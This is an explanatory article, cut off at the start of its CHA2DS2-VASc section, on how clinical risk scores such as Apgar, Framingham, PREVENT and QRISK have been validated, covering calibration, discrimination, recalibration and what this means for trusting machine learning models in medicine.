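# Clinical risk scores and trust in machine learning models: what decades of use show

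## What a clinical risk score is and how it is tested

A clinical risk score is a published rule that turns a few facts about a patient into points, or into a probability of a stated outcome, such as death within 30 days of an operation. Doctors have used simple scores since the 1950s to help decide whom to treat and whom to watch, and they can work out many of them by hand. Hospitals now also have machine learning models. A computer largely learns the form of these models from data, and they may use hundreds of measurements or a whole X-ray image. Many doctors trust the older scores because colleagues in many places have tested and used them for many years. The value of that record depends on what the tests examined, and one of the oldest scores, though famous, has a mixed record.

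### The Apgar score

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Obstetric Anesthesia and a Scorecard for Newborns, 1949-1958*, the Apgar score began when a medical resident asked how to make a quick, standard assessment of a newborn. Virginia Apgar, an anesthesiologist at Presbyterian Hospital in New York, jotted down five things to check. In *A Proposal for a New Method of Evaluation of the Newborn Infant*, Apgar (1953) turned the list into a score. One minute after birth, an observer gives the baby 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflex response and colour, for a total of up to 10. A heart rate of 100 or more earns 2 points, a slower one 1, and no heartbeat 0. A baby who breathes and cries strongly gets 2 for breathing, and one with irregular or shallow breaths gets 1.

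Apgar did not use statistics to set the weights. She judged heart rate the most important of the five signs and colour "by far the most unsatisfactory", since every baby is bluish at birth, yet each counts for up to two points. The MSD Manuals' *Apgar Score* notes that colour may also be less useful for prognosis in non-White newborns. The evidence was limited too. Of 1,021 babies with a score, all from one hospital over seven and a half months, 12 died: 9 of the 65 who scored 0 to 2 (14%), 2 of the 182 who scored 3 to 7 (1.1%) and 1 of the 774 who scored 8 to 10 (0.13%). For comparison, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb that a test of a prediction model on new patients needs at least 100 to 200 events (here, deaths).

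The Apgar score spread for other reasons. Doctors had been timing a newborn's first breath or first cry, but after heavy sedation of the mother a baby would often breathe once and then stop for minutes, and some babies never cried. Apgar later recalled in *The Newborn (Apgar) Scoring System* that the five signs needed no special equipment and that delivery room staff learned them without difficulty. By the early 1960s many hospitals were using the score. In 1961 a doctor in Denver wrote to tell Apgar that a resident there had turned her surname into a mnemonic for the five signs (appearance, pulse, grimace, activity, respiration), which also caught on.

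Scoring also made it somebody's job to look at the baby, at a time when staff mostly attended to the mother and often left the newborn to a junior resident. Richard Smiley, an anesthesiologist at the same hospital, argues in NewYork-Presbyterian's *It Happened Here* that having to assign a score "created an imperative to act". That is plausible, but scoring could have had this effect on staff even if the score predicted rather badly.

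Much good evidence on death came decades later, after hospitals had added a second scoring at five minutes. Casey, McIntire and Leveno (2001), in *The continuing value of the Apgar score*, reviewed 151,891 births. Among babies born at term, 244 per 1,000 with a five-minute score of 0 to 3 died as newborns, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 with a score of 7 to 10. The relative risk of death associated with the lowest scores was eight times that associated with very acidic umbilical cord blood, which some investigators had proposed as a more objective measure.

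Mu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Apgar score and neonatal mortality in China*, found the same steep gradient in 6.6 million births at 438 hospitals. Of the babies with the lowest scores, 28.7% died, compared with 8.3% of those with 4 to 6 and 0.06% of those with 7 to 10. These rates are not directly comparable with the American ones, because they include preterm babies and count deaths only until the mother went home. Razaz, Cnattingius and Joseph (2019), in *Association between Apgar scores of 7 to 9 and neonatal mortality*, found that mortality differs even within the normal range. Among 1.55 million Swedish babies with scores in that range, those with 9 at ten minutes had nearly five times the odds of newborn death of those with 10.

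The Apgar score describes a baby's condition and gives no predicted risk, so none of these studies could show that its predictions were wrong. The risk that goes with a total of 8, for example, depends on the baby. In *Five-Minute Apgar Scores and Its Prognostic Value for Mortality and Severe Morbidity*, a study of 7,396 very preterm infants in several countries, 6.9% of those with a score of 7 or more died in hospital. That is more than 300 times the newborn death rate that Casey and colleagues found for the same scores at term. If Apgar had printed a percentage beside each total, it would have been badly wrong for one group or the other, and wrong again as newborn care improved. Because the score has no percentages attached, it cannot lose its calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk) as a forecast can, which is probably part of why it has lasted so long.

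The scoring does vary. Apgar found that in a large American study the share of babies given a perfect 10 at one minute ranged from 0.6% to 31.1% between hospitals, although specially trained observers did nearly all of the scoring. She had a strong impression that obstetricians scored babies higher than other staff did, and advised that whoever delivers the baby should not score it. Scoring still varied after half a century of practice. Razaz and colleagues cite international comparisons in which the share of babies scoring 10 at five minutes ranges from 8.8% to 92.7% between countries.

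People have also used the score to make predictions it cannot support. Spong, Wachtel and colleagues warned in *The Apgar score* that doctors had used it "inappropriately" to predict neurologic outcome in babies born at term. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists went further in *The Apgar Score* (2015), stating that the score does not predict an individual baby's death or neurologic outcome and that nobody should use it for that. The death rates above don't contradict this, because they describe groups of babies rather than individuals.

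*Cerebral Palsy Risk by Combined Apgar Score and Umbilical Cord Blood pH* (Pedersen, Lindhard and colleagues, 2026) followed 825,159 Danish children who survived their first year. Those with an Apgar score of 0 to 3 had 49 times the risk of cerebral palsy of those with normal scores. But only about one child in a thousand in this group had cerebral palsy, and even among the 145 survivors with both the lowest scores and the most acid cord blood, only 22 (15.2%) had it. Of 631 children with cerebral palsy for whom the researchers tabulated both measures, 549 had scored 7 or more. Pedersen and colleagues point out that lawyers in birth injury cases nevertheless put great weight on the score. The evidence from millions of births about newborn death does not support this use, because a score's track record in one use does not carry over to another.

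### How a regression becomes a points score

Apgar chose her points by judgement. Many later scores, including the Framingham score for heart disease, start from a regression, a statistical procedure that uses data from past patients to estimate how much weight each fact should have. The usual form for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression, in which each fact about the patient adds a fixed amount, its coefficient, to the logarithm of the odds (the "log odds"). The odds are the probability that the outcome happens divided by the probability that it does not.

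Take an invented model for death after surgery with three yes-or-no items: age over 75, kidney disease, and an emergency operation. Suppose the coefficients come out at 0.7, 0.7 and 1.4, and the intercept, which is the starting value for a patient with none of the three, at -4. Then

log odds of death = -4 + 0.7 × (over 75) + 0.7 × (kidney disease) + 1.4 × (emergency)

where each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A patient with none of the three has log odds of -4, which converts to a risk of about 2%. A patient with all three has -4 + 2.8 = -1.2, a risk of about 23%.

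Dividing every coefficient by the smallest one removes the decimals. Old age and kidney disease become 1 point each and an emergency operation 2, so the total runs from 0 to 4, and each point roughly doubles the odds of death. The doctor adds up the points and reads the risk off a short printed table. In this example the coefficients divide exactly. With real data the first two might be 0.62 and 0.79, and rounding both to one point loses a little accuracy but keeps the arithmetic simple enough for anyone to do at the bedside.

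Published rules vary enormously in how much data they are based on. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) compares several that surgeons and anesthetists use. POSSUM, a British score from 1991, was developed with data from 1,372 patients in Liverpool. SORT, a later British tool for predicting death within 30 days of surgery, is a six-item logistic regression built on data from more than 16,000 patients at many hospitals. The American College of Surgeons built its calculator on data from 1.4 million patients at 393 hospitals.

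A machine learning model does not have to add a fixed amount for each fact about a patient. A neural network (layers of simple calculations with adjustable weights) or a set of boosted trees (hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) can let the effect of one measurement depend on many others. Bedford and colleagues call the boundary between machine learning and traditional statistics unclear, but it hardly matters for testing, because both kinds of model produce a number for each patient that researchers can check against what happened.

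### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

That check has two parts. The first is discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. The usual measure is the c-statistic. If the outcome is death, this is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. For yes-or-no outcomes, the c-statistic is the same as the AUROC, the more common name in machine learning. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that what counts as a good value depends on the setting.

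Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the share of patients who have the outcome. If a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 200 patients, about 20 of them should have the outcome. The simplest summary is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of observed events divided by the number predicted. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk.

A model can be good at ranking patients by risk but bad at estimating how large their risks are, or the reverse. Suppose a hospital applies the invented surgical score to 1,000 patients. The predicted risks add up to about 50 deaths, but only 30 patients die.

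| Points | Patients | Predicted risk | Deaths predicted | Deaths observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 380 | 1.8% | 6.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 300 | 3.6% | 10.7 | 6 |
| 2 | 210 | 6.9% | 14.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 75 | 13.0% | 9.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 35 | 23.1% | 8.1 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | about 50 | 30 |

The observed-to-expected ratio is 30/50, or 0.6, so the score overstates the danger to patients at every level. It still ranks them equally well. Patients with more points die more often, and the c-statistic is 0.72, the same as if all 50 predicted deaths had occurred. The c-statistic depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving them all would not change it. The overestimate is therefore easy to correct. Lowering the intercept from -4 to about -4.55 reduces the predicted total to 30 without changing the order of the patients. Statisticians call this kind of adjustment to current event rates recalibration.

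POSSUM is a similar, real example. Its critics found that it overestimated deaths among low-risk patients, and a later version, P-POSSUM, kept the same 18 items but changed their weights. In the studies that Bedford and colleagues summarise, the two rank patients about equally well, with median c-statistics of 0.82 and 0.81, so the c-statistics alone give no reason to prefer the newer version. But the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predictions are properly spread out and below 1 when they are too extreme, improved from 0.86 to 1.03.

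Which of the two properties matters more depends on the decision. A good ranking may be enough for putting patients in order. But Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a doctor who recommends a biopsy whenever the estimated risk of aggressive prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the model overstates the risk, the doctor will send many men for biopsies they do not need, however well the model ranks them.

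### Where the test patients come from

A model nearly always looks good on the patients used to build it, because it overfits, picking up accidents of that particular group along with the real patterns. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with data from a trial in more than 20,000 injured patients. They built models to predict death from four real predictors and ten items of random noise, repeating the process 500 times at each of several sample sizes. A model built on all the data had a c-statistic of 0.815. For models built on the small samples and tested on the same patients, the c-statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

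Developers try to correct for this overestimate through internal validation, which uses only the original patients. They may hold back a random part of the data for testing, or rebuild the model on many resampled versions of the data and measure how much its performance drops. The test patients still come from the same hospitals and years, so these tests don't show how well the model will perform in other hospitals or years.

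External validation tests the model on patients other than those it was built on, from another place or another period. Performance can drop considerably. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease in which the median c-statistic was 0.76 in the developers' own data and 0.64 in new patients. About a third of the loss arose because the new patients resembled one another more closely, which makes them harder for any model to rank by risk. Differences in measurement also affect performance. For example, the Wells score, which doctors use when they suspect a clot in the lung, includes a judgement of whether any other diagnosis is less likely than a clot, and clinicians agree only moderately on that judgement.

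Testing a score on new patients from a later period is called temporal validation. Researchers use it to detect calibration drift, the growing mismatch between predicted and observed risks as patients, care and records change. A single external test covers one place and one period, so Collins and colleagues think it is misleading to call a model "validated" after only one such test.

All of these tests check whether the predictions are right. To find out whether patients do better when doctors have the predictions, researchers need a trial in which they randomly assign patients, wards or hospitals to care with or without the model and compare what happens. An accurate model can easily show no benefit in such a trial, because the doctors may already have known which patients were in danger, there may be no treatment that helps them, or the warning may come too late. Smiley's view that scoring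 newborns saved lives is a claim about the effect of using a score, so the huge studies linking low Apgar scores to death are not evidence for or against it.

The two kinds of evidence can conflict. If a model flags high-risk patients and their doctors then save some of them, fewer will die than the model predicted. Van Calster and colleagues observe that its predictions may then no longer look accurate in the next validation study. Nobody could tell from the death counts alone whether the model had helped doctors save patients or had gone out of date.

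### Two kinds of black box

Critics of machine learning in medicine often object that the models are black boxes, meaning that users cannot see how the model reaches its output. This can be because the model is too complex to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. A neural network can have millions of weights, and its developers could publish all of them without making its reasoning any clearer to a doctor. Even the simple three-item surgical score would be a black box if a company sold the totals and kept the points secret.

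A complex model can be tested even if it is hard to inspect. Van Calster and colleagues describe a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) that looked for hip fractures in X-rays. On a randomly held-back set of images, its c-statistic was 0.78. When researchers compared fracture cases only with non-fracture cases of similar age, sex and weight and a similar history of falls and pain, the figure fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on hospital details, such as the make of scanner and how urgently the doctor had ordered the image, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill had to do with the circumstances of the X-ray rather than the bone. The researchers found this out by running the model on well-chosen test cases, without having to follow the network's arithmetic.

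Outsiders may be unable to run such a test on a secret model. If the owner controls access, they can examine the model only on the owner's terms, or must wait for a hospital that has bought it to compare its outputs with patients' outcomes. This is a good reason for developers to make the model itself available for independent external validation, as Van Calster and colleagues recommend. Of the two kinds of black box, the secret one seems the more serious obstacle to trust, although a doctor who has to explain a decision to a patient may well disagree.

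Few models of any kind have a record comparable to the Apgar score's. Collins and colleagues report more than 600 prognostic models for COVID-19 and over 300 for cardiovascular disease, and note that very few prediction models are in routine use. When a score has been used for decades, does that record justify believing that its percentages are accurate, that it ranks patients correctly, that it benefits them, or only that it is convenient? And can a newer model earn the same trust without decades of use, even if its users cannot understand it or are not allowed to inspect it?

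## Predicting heart disease: from Framingham to PREVENT

Unlike the Apgar score, heart disease scores give each patient a percentage risk, which researchers can check by following people for ten years. In dozens of populations, they found that the percentages were usually too high, sometimes by a factor of two, but that the scores ranked patients by risk much more accurately. American guideline writers have replaced the equations twice, and the most recent replacement, in 2026, changed whether millions of people qualify for treatment.

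### How a study of one town came to guide treatment

In 1948 the US National Heart Institute began studying 5,209 people aged 30 to 62 in Framingham, Massachusetts, who did not have cardiovascular disease (disease of the heart and blood vessels, including stroke). According to *Identification of the Framingham Risk Score by an Entropy-Based Rule Model*, the causes of heart disease were then poorly understood, and the investigators wanted to learn what people who later fell ill had in common. In 1961 William Kannel, a director of the study, reported the first six years of follow-up. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and a thickened heart muscle all predicted coronary heart disease, the narrowing of the heart's arteries that causes angina and heart attacks. Kannel coined the term "risk factors" to describe these predictors.

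The investigators, who had set out to study why people fall ill, then used logistic regression to combine the risk factors in one equation. By 1976 Kannel was recommending such equations as an "economic and efficient method of identifying persons at high cardiovascular risk" who needed preventive treatment, according to the American Society for Preventive Cardiology's *Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk assessment*.

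Later equations added the children of the first participants. The ones that British doctors used drew on 5,573 men and women aged 30 to 74, with about 12 years of follow-up. Brindle, Emberson and colleagues (2003), in *Predictive accuracy of the Framingham coronary risk score in British men*, print the version for coronary events in men. It starts with a number, μ, from which each risk factor subtracts:

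μ = 15.5303 - 0.9119 × log(systolic blood pressure) - 0.2767 × (smoker) - 0.7181 × log(total cholesterol / HDL cholesterol) - 0.5865 × (thickened heart muscle) - 1.4792 × log(age) - 0.1759 × (diabetes)

The logarithms are natural ones, and smoking, thickened heart muscle and diabetes each count as 1 for yes and 0 for no. HDL is the form of cholesterol that goes with lower risk. Roughly speaking, μ is the logarithm of the number of years until a coronary event, so a lower μ means a higher risk. Two more steps turn it into a ten-year probability:

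σ = exp(-0.3155 - 0.2784 × (μ - 4.4181))

risk = 1 - exp(-exp((log 10 - μ) / σ))

For a 55-year-old man who smokes and has a systolic blood pressure of 140, a cholesterol ratio of 5, no diabetes and a normal heart muscle, μ is 3.66 and the risk is about 20%. If he did not smoke, his risk would be about 13%.

Few doctors would calculate the formula by hand, and a 1998 version replaced it with points for age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease* reports c-statistics of 0.69 in men and 0.72 in women for this version. These figures are modest, especially since they come from the people whose data produced the score.

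Guideline writers based treatment recommendations on predicted risk. The national plan for coronary heart disease in England and Wales called for doctors to find people with a ten-year risk of 30% or more and offer them advice and treatment. According to *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2*, British advisers set a threshold of 20% in 2007 for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. American guidelines later advised doctors to consider statins from 7.5%. These thresholds are not directly comparable, because the first refers to the risk of coronary disease alone and the other two also include the risk of stroke.

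### Framingham's percentages in other populations

Framingham was a white, middle-class town, and researchers wondered early on whether its equations would work elsewhere. *Validation of the Framingham coronary heart disease prediction scores* (2001) reports a test on 23,424 people in six other American cohorts. The equations predicted five-year risk reasonably well for white and Black men and women, but overestimated it for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women.

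In Britain, Peter Brindle relied on Framingham-based scores every day in his practice and began to suspect that they were wrong, according to the University of Bristol. He and his colleagues applied the equations to 6,643 men aged 40 to 59 from 24 towns, who had joined a heart study between 1978 and 1980. The equations predicted 1,062 coronary events over ten years, but 677 occurred, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.64. They predicted 270 coronary deaths, and 183 occurred, a ratio of 0.68.

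The overestimate was about the same proportion at every level of risk, so Brindle and colleagues could correct most of it by dividing each man's prediction by 1.57. This lowers the 55-year-old smoker's 20% to a little under 13% and doesn't change the ranking of the men. Other researchers recalibrate more formally, keeping Framingham's coefficients but replacing its average risk factor levels and average event rate with local ones. The University of Edinburgh's *Re-calibration methods* describes this method. The American researchers used it for the three groups with inflated predictions, and the equations then worked well.

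Anyone who recalibrated the equation also had to reconsider the British treatment threshold of 30%. Before recalibration, 444 of the 6,643 men had a predicted risk of 30% or more, including 106 of the 677 who went on to have a coronary event. Afterwards, only about 0.5% of the men were above 30%, including just 12 of the 677. If doctors had used the accurate percentages with the same threshold, they would have treated almost nobody. The high threshold had looked workable because the original equation overestimated risk.

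Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, gathered 112 external validations of two Framingham versions and their American successor, the Pooled Cohort Equations. The pooled observed-to-expected ratios ran from 0.58 to 0.79, depending on the equation and the sex of the patients, so the equations predicted more events than occurred. The overestimate was worse in Europe than in the United States, and worse for people at high risk. Adjusting the baseline risk alone often brought the ratio much closer to 1. The c-statistic improved only when researchers re-estimated more of the equation, and then only slightly. Damen and colleagues infer that age, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes are still related to heart disease in much the same way, and that populations differ mainly in their background rate.

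More than 80% of the validations had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, often because the researchers had ignored missing data, but leaving out the weaker validations did not change the pooled results. Damen and colleagues also expected the overestimate to grow over the years as treatment improved, but could not confirm this statistically. The equations were old, and they were also used in countries with different rates of heart disease. Coronary mortality in England and Wales in 1980, for instance, was 30% lower than in the United States in 1970.

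The equations overestimated risk in some populations and underestimated it in others. In Korea a Framingham equation predicted roughly three to six times as many coronary events as occurred, yet Damen and colleagues list Chinese and Korean populations in which the Pooled Cohort Equations predicted too few events. Recalibration did not always correct the errors. In *Framingham risk score for predicting cardiovascular disease in older adults*, Leung, Lin and colleagues found that the score still overestimated risk in a large group of older people in Hong Kong even after they recalibrated it.

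The Framingham score also ranked older people poorly by risk. *Framingham Risk Score and Alternatives for Prediction of Coronary Heart Disease* reports a c-statistic of only 0.58 among 2,193 Americans with an average age of 73.5. The score also underestimated their risk, by 51% in women and 8% in men. Recalibration improved the predicted risks but not the ranking. Much of any cardiovascular score's ability to rank people comes from age, which helps little when everyone is about the same age.

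### The Pooled Cohort Equations

In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association replaced Framingham with the Pooled Cohort Equations. The equations used data from several cohorts that were more diverse than Framingham's, predicted strokes as well as coronary events, and had separate versions for men and women and for Black and white patients. Some of the data went back to the 1970s, before the first statin came on the market in 1987.

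They also overestimated risk. *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* reports two tests with about ten years of follow-up. In a group of research cohorts, predicted risk was too high by 22% in white women and 48% in Black men, with other groups in between. Among members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health care organisation, it was too high by 68% in white women and 125% in Black men. Recalibration brought the predictions closer to the observed rates in every group except white women, but did not change the c-statistics (0.65 to 0.74).

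| Equation | Patients | Observed-to-expected ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham, coronary events | British men | 0.64 | Brindle and colleagues |
| Framingham, 1998 version | Men, pooled from several countries | 0.58 | Damen and colleagues |
| Framingham, 2002 version | Women, pooled from several countries | 0.79 | Damen and colleagues |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | White women, research cohorts | 0.82 | *Risk-enhancing factors* |
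| Pooled Cohort Equations | Black men, research cohorts | 0.68 | *Risk-enhancing factors* |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | White women, Kaiser | 0.60 | *Risk-enhancing factors* |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | Black men, Kaiser | 0.44 | *Risk-enhancing factors* |

Successful treatment may explain some of the gap, since doctors now give statins and blood pressure drugs to many people with high predicted risk. Researchers who work from hospital records may also miss some heart attacks, which could add to the gap. At Kaiser, however, a wider search of the diagnosis codes reduced the largest overestimate only from 125% to 106%, so missed events of that kind explain little of it. Damen and colleagues could not separate the effect of treatment from other causes, because few studies had recorded who started taking drugs during follow-up.

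Damen and colleagues roughly estimated how much this mattered for patients at the 7.5% threshold by comparing average predicted and observed risks in groups of patients. For 82% of people, both risks were on the same side of the threshold. For 17%, the predicted risk was above 7.5% and the observed risk below it, so their doctors might have offered them a drug because their risk was overestimated. The reverse was true for only 1%.

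### PREVENT and the new thresholds

The American Heart Association published the PREVENT equations in 2023. HealthDay's *AHA* reports that they were built on data from 3,281,919 people in 25 datasets and tested on 3,330,085 people in 21 others. The original Framingham cohort was less than a thousandth the size of these two samples combined. In the external test, the median c-statistics were 0.794 in women and 0.757 in men, and the calibration slopes for the two sexes were 0.94 and 1.03, both close to the ideal of 1.

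PREVENT still uses mostly the same inputs as Framingham. The basic version uses age, sex, total and HDL cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes, smoking and whether the patient takes statins or blood pressure drugs. It adds a measure of kidney function, and doctors can enter further items, such as a measure of long-term blood sugar and an index of social deprivation, according to *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*. PREVENT also estimates the risk of heart failure, and for people aged 30 to 59 it gives a 30-year risk as well as a 10-year risk.

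Other researchers soon tested PREVENT. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that it predicted fatal events in a nationally representative American sample better than the Pooled Cohort Equations, in both ranking and calibration. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion in 361,778 primary care patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic. The main improvement is in the predicted percentages, and the gain in ranking is not large everywhere. Among 559,241 adults followed for a median of ten years, the basic version of PREVENT and the Pooled Cohort Equations had the same c-statistic, 0.741.

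PREVENT's developers left out race, partly because of objections to treating it as a biological fact about a patient. The older equations gave Black patients a higher baseline risk, so without race in the equations fewer of them reach a treatment threshold. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, point out that Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease more often than white Americans and already receive fewer of the statins that guidelines recommend for them. They fear that this gap in treatment will widen. But the older equations overestimated risk most in Black men, so some of the lost recommendations rested on estimates that were too high. We can't tell which effect is larger until there is evidence on who has heart attacks under the new rules.

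The first major guideline to use PREVENT was the 2025 American guideline on high blood pressure, discussed in *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*. The second, on dyslipidemia (unhealthy levels of cholesterol and other blood fats), replaced the 2018 cholesterol guideline in March 2026. It recommends PREVENT for adults aged 30 to 79 who have no known disease of the arteries and whose LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, is neither very low nor very high. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) lists the new categories of ten-year risk: low (below 3%), borderline (3% to below 5%), intermediate (5% to below 10%) and high (10% or more).

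The guideline writers had to change the thresholds for the reason the British data had shown in 2003. PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than the old ones, so under the old thresholds many people would have lost their statin recommendation, 14 to 17 million American adults according to two earlier analyses. The writers justified the new starting point of 3% partly with trials in which statins did more good than harm at that level of risk. According to Guideline Central's summary, they also noted that about as many adults would qualify for a discussion of statins at 3% on PREVENT as at 5% on the old equations, so the new threshold would not greatly change existing practice.

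Diao and colleagues estimated the effects from national survey data on 24,199 adults. They counted everyone who already takes a statin or would qualify for one. Switching to PREVENT and keeping the 7.5% threshold would reduce the number of people covered by the guideline's strongest recommendations by 10.4 million. Lowering the threshold to 5% would bring back 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million. The number of men with a recommendation would fall by 3.5 million, while the number of women would rise by 0.6 million. The share of Black adults with a recommendation would fall by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for white adults.

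When the weaker recommendations are included, the total instead rises by 20.8 million, from 86.2 million to 107.0 million. Under these recommendations, doctors may reasonably consider a statin for people with a ten-year risk of 3% or more, and for anyone aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is at least 10%. Most Americans aged 40 to 59 meet the 30-year criterion. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) describes a separate study of the same change, which counted only adults who were not yet on treatment and had no arterial disease. In that group, the share eligible for statins rose from 26% to 41%, or nearly 25 million more people.

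Most of this expansion depends on the 30-year risk prediction, which has the least evidence behind it. PREVENT's developers followed people for 4.8 years on average, so very few can have been observed for close to 30 years. Supporters of the change argue that damage to the arteries builds up over a lifetime and that starting statins early can reduce it. This is a reasonable case for treating younger people, but it does not show that a predicted 30-year risk of 10% is accurate. A full test on today's 35-year-olds will not be possible until the 2050s, when many of them will have taken statins for decades.

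### QRISK and the nineteen methods

To avoid relying on risk percentages from another population, British researchers derived QRISK from a large database of general practice records in England and Wales. They have since re-estimated it on newer records as QRISK2 and QRISK3. Because general practices collect these records anyway, the developers can update the predictions as the event rate changes without recruiting a new cohort each time. Americans have instead kept each equation for about a decade and then replaced it, together with the thresholds.

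But general practice records are often incomplete, because doctors record what they happen to need, whereas Framingham's investigators examined every participant. In a set of English records that researchers selected by the same rules as for QRISK3, the cholesterol ratio was missing for 65% of patients and body mass index for 40%, so the researchers had to fill the gaps with statistical estimates.

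Those records came from 3.66 million patients at 391 practices. In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) used them to test whether different methods predict the same risk for the same person. They compared 19 methods, including QRISK3, Framingham, other regressions, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks. All except Framingham used the same predictors. They built their own models on three quarters of the patients and tested all 19 methods on the remaining quarter.

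All 19 models had c-statistics of about 0.87. That is higher than PREVENT's, but the patients were aged 25 to 84, and a wide range of ages makes ranking easier. The models gave very different risks for the same patients. Patients with a QRISK3 risk of about 10% (9.5% to 10.5%) had risks of 2.9% to 9.2% in one random forest, 2.4% to 7.2% in one neural network and 2.2% to 5.8% in one logistic regression. Of the 223,815 patients with a QRISK3 risk above 7.5%, 57.8% would fall below that threshold with another model. A doctor who switched software could therefore stop offering statins to more than half of these patients, and comparing the models' c-statistics would not reveal the difference.

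Much of the disagreement comes from how models handle censored records, those of the many patients who move away or change doctors before ten years are up. QRISK3 uses a form of regression that counts each patient only for the time they are registered with the practice. Ordinary logistic regression and most standard machine learning software use only whether the patient had a recorded event, so they treat someone who left after two years without one as healthy for all ten. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% risk, spread evenly over ten years, and half of them leave after five. The practice will record about 75 events instead of 100, and a model that ignores the departures will estimate a risk of 7.5%.

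The results fit this explanation. For 95% of patients, the neural network's estimate was between 23.2 percentage points below QRISK3's and 0.1 points above it. Nearly all the differences ran in one direction, which random disagreement would not produce. The 57.8% therefore partly reflects one avoidable mistake, which affected simple logistic regression as badly as the neural networks. But censoring does not explain all the disagreement. When Li and colleagues removed the patients who had left early, the size of the predictions changed but the spread between methods did not shrink. The same algorithm also gave the same patient different risks in two software packages.

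Li and colleagues conclude that doctors should prefer models like QRISK3, which handle censoring and can be explained. Their results directly support choosing models that handle censoring. The case for choosing explainable models is weaker, because complex models can handle censoring too. Methods for this already existed, although the software of the time could not cope with millions of patients. The finding is also a reason for caution about simple scores, because if many methods rank people equally well but disagree about the individual, a patient's "10%" depends partly on which method the developers happened to choose.

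Machine learning has improved risk ranking only modestly where researchers have tested it on ordinary risk factors. *Pre-existing and machine learning-based models for cardiovascular risk prediction* reports a c-statistic of 0.751 for the best neural network and 0.738 for the Pooled Cohort Equations in 222,998 Korean adults. The studies behind the change in American guidelines, including the 2025 comparison by Yan and colleagues, compared regression models only with each other.

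### Does giving doctors the score prevent heart attacks?

The evidence so far concerns whether the predictions are right. To find out whether using risk scores benefits patients, Karmali, Persell and colleagues (2017) reviewed 41 trials with 194,035 participants in *Risk scoring for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*. The review was for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. In each trial, some patients' doctors or clinics systematically received or worked out a cardiovascular risk score, and others gave their usual care.

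Only three of the trials, with 99,070 participants, could be used to compare heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events. These happened to 5.4% of people in the scoring groups and 5.3% in the others, a relative risk of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.08). Scoring changed care somewhat. Among people at higher risk, 15.7% started or stepped up a cholesterol-lowering drug, compared with 10.7% under usual care, and for blood pressure drugs the figures were 17.2% and 11.4%. The scoring groups also had lower systolic blood pressure, by about 2.8 mmHg on average, and lower total cholesterol, by 0.1 mmol/L. Karmali and colleagues rate all of this evidence as low-quality.

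The result for heart attacks and strokes is weaker evidence against the scores than it looks, because the trials were too small to detect the likely benefit. Among 1,000 people with a ten-year risk of 15%, we would expect 150 events. If scoring puts an extra 5% of them on a statin, those 50 people would otherwise have had 7 or 8 events. Statins reduce cardiovascular events by about 26% in people without previous disease, so the extra prescriptions would prevent about two. Blood pressure drugs might prevent a few more. A fall from 150 events to 146 or so is a relative risk of about 0.97, which is well inside the confidence interval.

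The same arithmetic explains why a more accurate equation may do little by itself. Even when doctors had a score, they did not start or strengthen a cholesterol drug for about 84% of the higher-risk patients, though some of those patients were no doubt already taking one or did not want it. Doctors' confidence in the scores has rested largely on the strong trial evidence for statins, the fact that the risk factors have predicted heart disease in one population after another, and the authority of the guidelines. No trial has yet shown that calculating the percentage saves lives, and none of the 41 trials in the Cochrane review tested PREVENT, because the review's search ended in March 2016.

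## CHA2DS2-VASc: wide use with modest accuracy

In atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of heart rhythm, blood can pool in the heart and clot, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. According to the 2024 guideline of the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), untreated atrial fibrillation raises the risk of ischemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery, about fivefold. Anticoagulants ("blood thinners") such as warfarin prevent about two-thirds of these strokes, but they can cause serious bleeding, sometimes in the brain. For a patient at low risk of stroke, the drug may do more harm than good, so doctors have to decide who should take it.

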